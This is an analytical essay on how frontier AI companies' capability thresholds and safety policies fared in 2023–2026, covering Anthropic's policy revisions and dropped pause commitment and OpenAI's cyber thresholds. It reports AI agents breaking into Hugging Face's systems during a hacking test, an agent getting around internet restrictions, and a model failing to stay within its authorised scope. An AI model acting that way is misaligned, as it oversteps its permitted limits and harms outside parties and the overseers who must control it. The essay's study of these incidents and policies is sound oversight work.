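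Finally, a company may reinterpret a threshold to avoid the consequences of crossing it. If crossing it would delay a valuable product by six months, managers would have a reason to decide that the wording is unclear or that it never described the real danger. A forecast that the company would cross the threshold that year could defeat itself by prompting managers to reinterpret the threshold, without any change in what the company's models can do.

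The recent changes to Anthropic's policy don't clearly support or refute this. Under version 3.0, a model met the novel-weapons threshold if it could significantly help teams with expert support make weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.4 requires a model to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which seems harder to meet. But it also lowers the damage to a level comparable with COVID-19, which is easier to meet. Anthropic said it made the changes to describe the threat better. The October 2026 roadmap still used the older description.

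Anthropic also declared its automated-research threshold met four months after last revising the wording, which it didn't need to do if it was revising thresholds to avoid meeting them. But the declaration didn't automatically require a pause, so it may have placed little burden on the company, and the hypothesis concerns thresholds that impose a large one. Outsiders could test the hypothesis more fairly by applying the old and new wording to the same evidence each time a company changes a threshold. If the old wording usually required stronger safeguards and the new wording didn't, that would be a reason to suspect reinterpretation, especially if companies left the wording of their more distant thresholds alone.

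## What happened when AI models reached the thresholds

By November 2026, OpenAI had declared that one of its models had passed the company's highest cyber threshold, and Anthropic had declared that its automated-research threshold had been met. The companies' decisions since 2023 give some evidence about whether forecasts of dangerous abilities lead developers to build safeguards, delay them, race each other, or reinterpret thresholds that would cost them money.

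Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which ran most of the tests, decided what the results meant and chose what to publish. METR is the main exception, because in autumn 2026 it examined Anthropic's research with access to material that the public hasn't seen. Anthropic's share prospectus may also be more reliable than its blog posts, since companies face legal penalties for misleading investors.

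### Safeguards built in advance

When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, it hoped that the thresholds would push its staff to build safeguards in time and that other companies would copy the idea. It also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act, and that governments would help with the strongest safeguards. In its February 2026 review, Anthropic concluded that the policy had led to safeguards and that other companies had copied it, but that it had produced little agreement about the risks and little help from governments.

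The best-documented safeguards are against chemical and biological weapons. In October 2024, Anthropic said it was building protections that included filters to check requests and answers as the model works, slower monitoring for anything the filters miss, and a procedure for responding when somebody finds a way around them. In May 2025, it switched on its ASL-3 protections.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without a policy very like the old version. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that researchers prioritized the filters largely because of pressure from the policy. The filters also needed help from people with other priorities, such as the engineers who run the models and the staff who handle customers' complaints about blocked requests, and the policy gave them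 a common goal. But Karnofsky is unsure whether that goal deserved so much effort. He also thinks the policy's effect on security was mixed, because staff concentrated on a few measures against theft when broader improvements might have been more valuable.

This is good evidence that expecting a dangerous ability can prompt a company to prepare for it. But it comes from an insider who helped design the policy, and there is no similar company without such a policy to compare with Anthropic. It also doesn't show that the safeguards prevented an attack, since nobody knows whether anyone would have used an unprotected model to make a weapon.

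The evidence on imitation is similar. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted policies like Anthropic's, and GovAI counts 11 other companies with such policies. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require them. Anthropic claims some of the credit, but Karnofsky and METR were promoting the idea in 2023, so some companies may have been responding to them rather than to Anthropic.

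### The zone of ambiguity

The thresholds turned out to be much less clear than Anthropic had expected. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, because answering questions about a virus is easier than growing one. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

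To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a trial in a real laboratory. Researchers gave 153 novices a series of practical tasks and randomly assigned them to use either AI models or only the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from a reduction of about 9 percentage points to an increase of about 6, so AI could have nearly doubled a novice's chance of finishing or reduced it.

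The models in the trial dated from mid-2025. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Trials like this will usually be out of date when they finish, because the organisers have to recruit people, prepare a laboratory and give the participants weeks to work, and they can't switch to a newer model halfway through without spoiling the comparison. Quick tests can be run on each new model as it comes out, but these no longer distinguished a dangerous model from a harmless one.

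Anthropic used the ASL-3 safeguards anyway, because it couldn't show that they were unnecessary. This is a sensible rule for a company's own product, but "we can't rule it out" is a weak argument for regulating an industry. Suppose that filters are worth using if there is at least a 5% chance that a model could help someone make a weapon, but a government will restrict every developer only if the chance is at least 50%. If the evidence suggests a 20% chance, the company should install the filters, but the government won't restrict anyone.

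Karnofsky now thinks he was wrong to imagine a single threshold that models would cross early enough for companies to act safely but late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed. Clearer evidence might not have been enough, since Anthropic also blames a political climate in which governments put competitiveness and economic growth first.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research was just as hard to judge. On February 10, 2026, the company decided that Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that ruling out this ability was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

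### Thresholds that changed as models approached them

Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold. Under the old policy, once a model reached that threshold, the company had to identify the main risks from models pursuing harmful goals and explain how it had reduced them. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of the policy kept only the higher threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up research, and removed this requirement.

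Anthropic similarly narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it switched on ASL-3. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. It now excluded any insider who was sophisticated or worked for a state. Anthropic reasoned that weapon-makers were more likely to get around the filters than to steal a model, and that few employees would be capable of stealing one.

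Both changes came when the old rules were about to apply or might soon have applied, as one would expect if managers reinterpret thresholds to avoid the consequences of crossing them. Karnofsky writes that under the old policy, staff would constantly have needed to argue that their models were below the thresholds or that their safeguards were good enough, because the alternative would have been dire for the company and, in his view, for the world. GovAI agrees that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed.

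But Anthropic also did things that this explanation doesn't predict. It applied ASL-3 without proof that its models needed it, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 after deciding that the model was below the threshold. A narrower version of the hypothesis fits the facts better, which is that Anthropic accepted burdens it could reasonably bear and changed the rules when following them might have stopped its work.

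### The end of the pause commitment

The most controversial change in version 3.0 was that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The reasons it gave were the ambiguity of the thresholds, the political climate, and the difficulty of meeting the higher standards alone.

In 2023 Anthropic left the higher standards largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. By early 2026, according to Karnofsky, its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would need those safeguards within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed attackers in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting them so severely that the effect would be similar.

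Of the cases on record, this is the closest to a company putting off preparation because a danger seemed distant. If Anthropic had settled on the standards in 2023, it could have spent two more years working towards them, but even that might not have been enough. The research organisation RAND considers the highest of its security levels "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies.

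The commitment to pause always had exceptions. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened this exception to cover any developer that passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means while the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready. According to GovAI, the main change is that Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and allow itself to weaken them if rivals did less, whereas it now promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

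Karnofsky argues that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He thinks a company should make a rigid promise only if it is confident that keeping it will be right, and he doesn't think anyone can yet specify when pausing alone would help. He expects that pausing alone now would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. In his experience, the policy worked best when it set difficult but achievable targets, like the filters, and worked badly when nobody could see how to meet them.

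Karnofsky admitted that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Readers of his post replied that Anthropic employees had encouraged this impression for years, and that people had relied on it, some in choosing careers. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. One critic argued that a company that can rewrite a promise whenever it likes has promised only to do what its leaders think best at the time.

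A forecast that a company will back down from a safety promise can be self-fulfilling, because it weakens the company's commercial reason to prepare. Suppose a company has promised to wait until its safeguards are ready, and missing the deadline for them would cost it $500 million in delayed sales. If its managers are certain that it will keep the promise, it is worth spending up to $500 million to meet the deadline. If they think there is an 80% chance that it will rewrite the promise instead, it is worth spending only up to $100 million. The safeguards are then less likely to be ready, so the company is more likely to have to choose between stopping work and rewriting the promise.

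GovAI's two analysts disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They reasoned that if Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have had to either pause and fall behind or use the exception, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk its models added. They preferred an open change, with more published information about risks, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

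Their argument is reasonable, but a promise can influence a company that might not keep it. As they point out, the old commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to the company's reputation. If the company instead published a report admitting to an unacceptable risk and justifying the release, it would probably cause less of an outcry than breaking a promise. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

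### What thresholds and incidents did at OpenAI

OpenAI went from its High cyber threshold to its Critical one in about seven months. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's February launch was the first the company treated as High, which it did as a precaution. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its next flagship, Astra, was Critical, and on September 1 it declared that Astra had reached that threshold.

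Other events that summer and autumn make the effect of the thresholds hard to isolate. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) describes a broader pause in September. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also dropped a planned release.

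| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High | Precaution under its cyber threshold |
| August 7 | Paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls | It could not rule out the Critical level |
| August 18 | Announced a two-week pause in some training | The attack on Hugging Face |
| September 1 | Limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers | It judged that Astra had reached the Critical level |
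| Late September | Paused other training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got around internet restrictions |
| Late September | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

The thresholds mainly affected how people could use Astra. Two days after declaring it Critical, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's 2025 policy had called for halting development at that level until the company had specified suitable safeguards, so the restrictions may have allowed development to continue when the policy would otherwise have stopped it.

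The broadest stoppages followed incidents. In August, OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until the 28th, but by then it had both a possible Critical model and the Hugging Face attack to worry about. The attack may itself have made staff more willing to call Astra Critical. We can't tell from the company's announcements what it would have done with only one of these reasons.

OpenAI reportedly shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, not because it had gained a new capability. The 2025 policy had no threshold for misaligned systems, so the decision came from ordinary testing and was not required by the policy's capability thresholds.

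The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also came about seven weeks before OpenAI declared any model Critical, its highest level of danger. A threshold can't give an early warning if the first clear evidence of danger is an accident that harms a real company.

### A doubling declared in advance

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had accelerated by less than the factor of 2 that would meet its automated-research threshold. Zinner reports that METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

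METR published a broader investigation on November 5. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. In interviews and informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. They may have been exaggerating, and progress may not speed up as much as their work does, for example if researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish.

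An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't show whether the true figure is above 2. Anthropic had reason to think that better data would come too late. In the prospectus it filed on October 26, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On November 9, it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. The next day, it declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

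The two statements are compatible, but outsiders can't check the forecast behind the second one. The filing did not name the future models or give the size and date of the acceleration Anthropic expected. Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from publishing forecasts of how future models would score.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard before training the model.

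Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would encourage developers to slow down because of dangers they expected, and the delay looks like an example of this. It came less than three weeks after the company declared the research threshold met. However, the policy did not require a delay at that threshold, and Amodei gave the new safety standard as the reason. The year's hacking incidents, some of which involved Anthropic's own models, may also have made the company stricter, even if none directly caused the delay.

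### Whether pessimism about rivals fulfils itself

Anthropic still promises to delay dangerous models if it has good evidence that it is well ahead, or that every close competitor has strong safeguards. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if it can do so at a similar or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay a model while it catches up.

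Conditions like these can make pessimism self-fulfilling. Suppose two companies would each hold back if they were at least 80% sure that the other would. If each puts the chance at 30%, neither holds back, but if each puts it at 90%, both do. Either way, the outcome seems to justify what they expected, as it can when a bank's depositors expect a run or expect none.

Anthropic's condition is stricter than the one in this example because it applies to every relevant competitor. If there were five competitors, and each independently had a 90% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five did would be about 59%.

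But pessimism is self-fulfilling only if the rivals would have responded to optimism. Karnofsky thinks that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If even one would, a forecast that somebody will press ahead is correct whatever Anthropic does. Otherwise, Anthropic's conditions may help produce the race it fears. The best test would be for a leading company to pause long enough to put itself at a disadvantage and see what its rivals did.

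The events of autumn 2026 come closest to that test. In September, Amodei called on the leading companies to slow down together. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, did not. A company gives up very little by supporting a slowdown, so the companies' support is only weak evidence that rivals would have joined one.

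Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence, because the company lost time. As far as its public statements show, Anthropic delayed without establishing that either of its conditions for a compulsory delay applied. It therefore showed some restraint despite its pessimism about rivals. But the delay was for about six weeks, and Amodei put the gap between leading American companies at a few months and their usual lead over Chinese ones at six to 12 months. So Anthropic could probably wait six weeks without losing its position for long.

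Anthropic has also shown how much it values that position. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for remarking that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin listed the remark alongside the abandoned pause commitment and Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had hurt Anthropic's business, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Both lists are consistent with a company that will make sacrifices for safety as long as it stays near the front.

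### Whether short timelines speed up the race

This record contains almost no direct evidence that publishing a forecast of powerful AI within a year or two makes rival developers hurry. Anthropic has published its forecast for early 2027, and OpenAI has said it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Neither company is known to have changed its schedule because of the other's date.

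Companies that order hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power may be reacting to a rival's forecast or to growing sales, so heavy spending doesn't settle the question. Investors who believe in short timelines can speed up development by funding it, even if forecasts don't affect how fast the engineers work.

Anthropic told METR that it had redacted confidential details that could accelerate other developers. A description of a training method could do that by showing a competitor how to copy it, but a date could speed up a competitor only by changing what it wanted or believed.

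Short timelines can also lead to calls for restraint. The leading companies expressed support for a slowdown in a year when they were forecasting rapid progress and their agents were breaking into other organisations' systems. That support is as hard to attribute to the forecasts as the spending is.

Researchers could get better evidence by finding forecasts that surprised the industry and comparing companies' hiring, chip orders and training schedules just before and after. METR's November report might serve as a test case, because its estimate of a doubling came from outside the company. If rivals brought forward their training runs in the following weeks, that would support the racing hypothesis, especially if companies that had already seen similar results internally changed their plans less.
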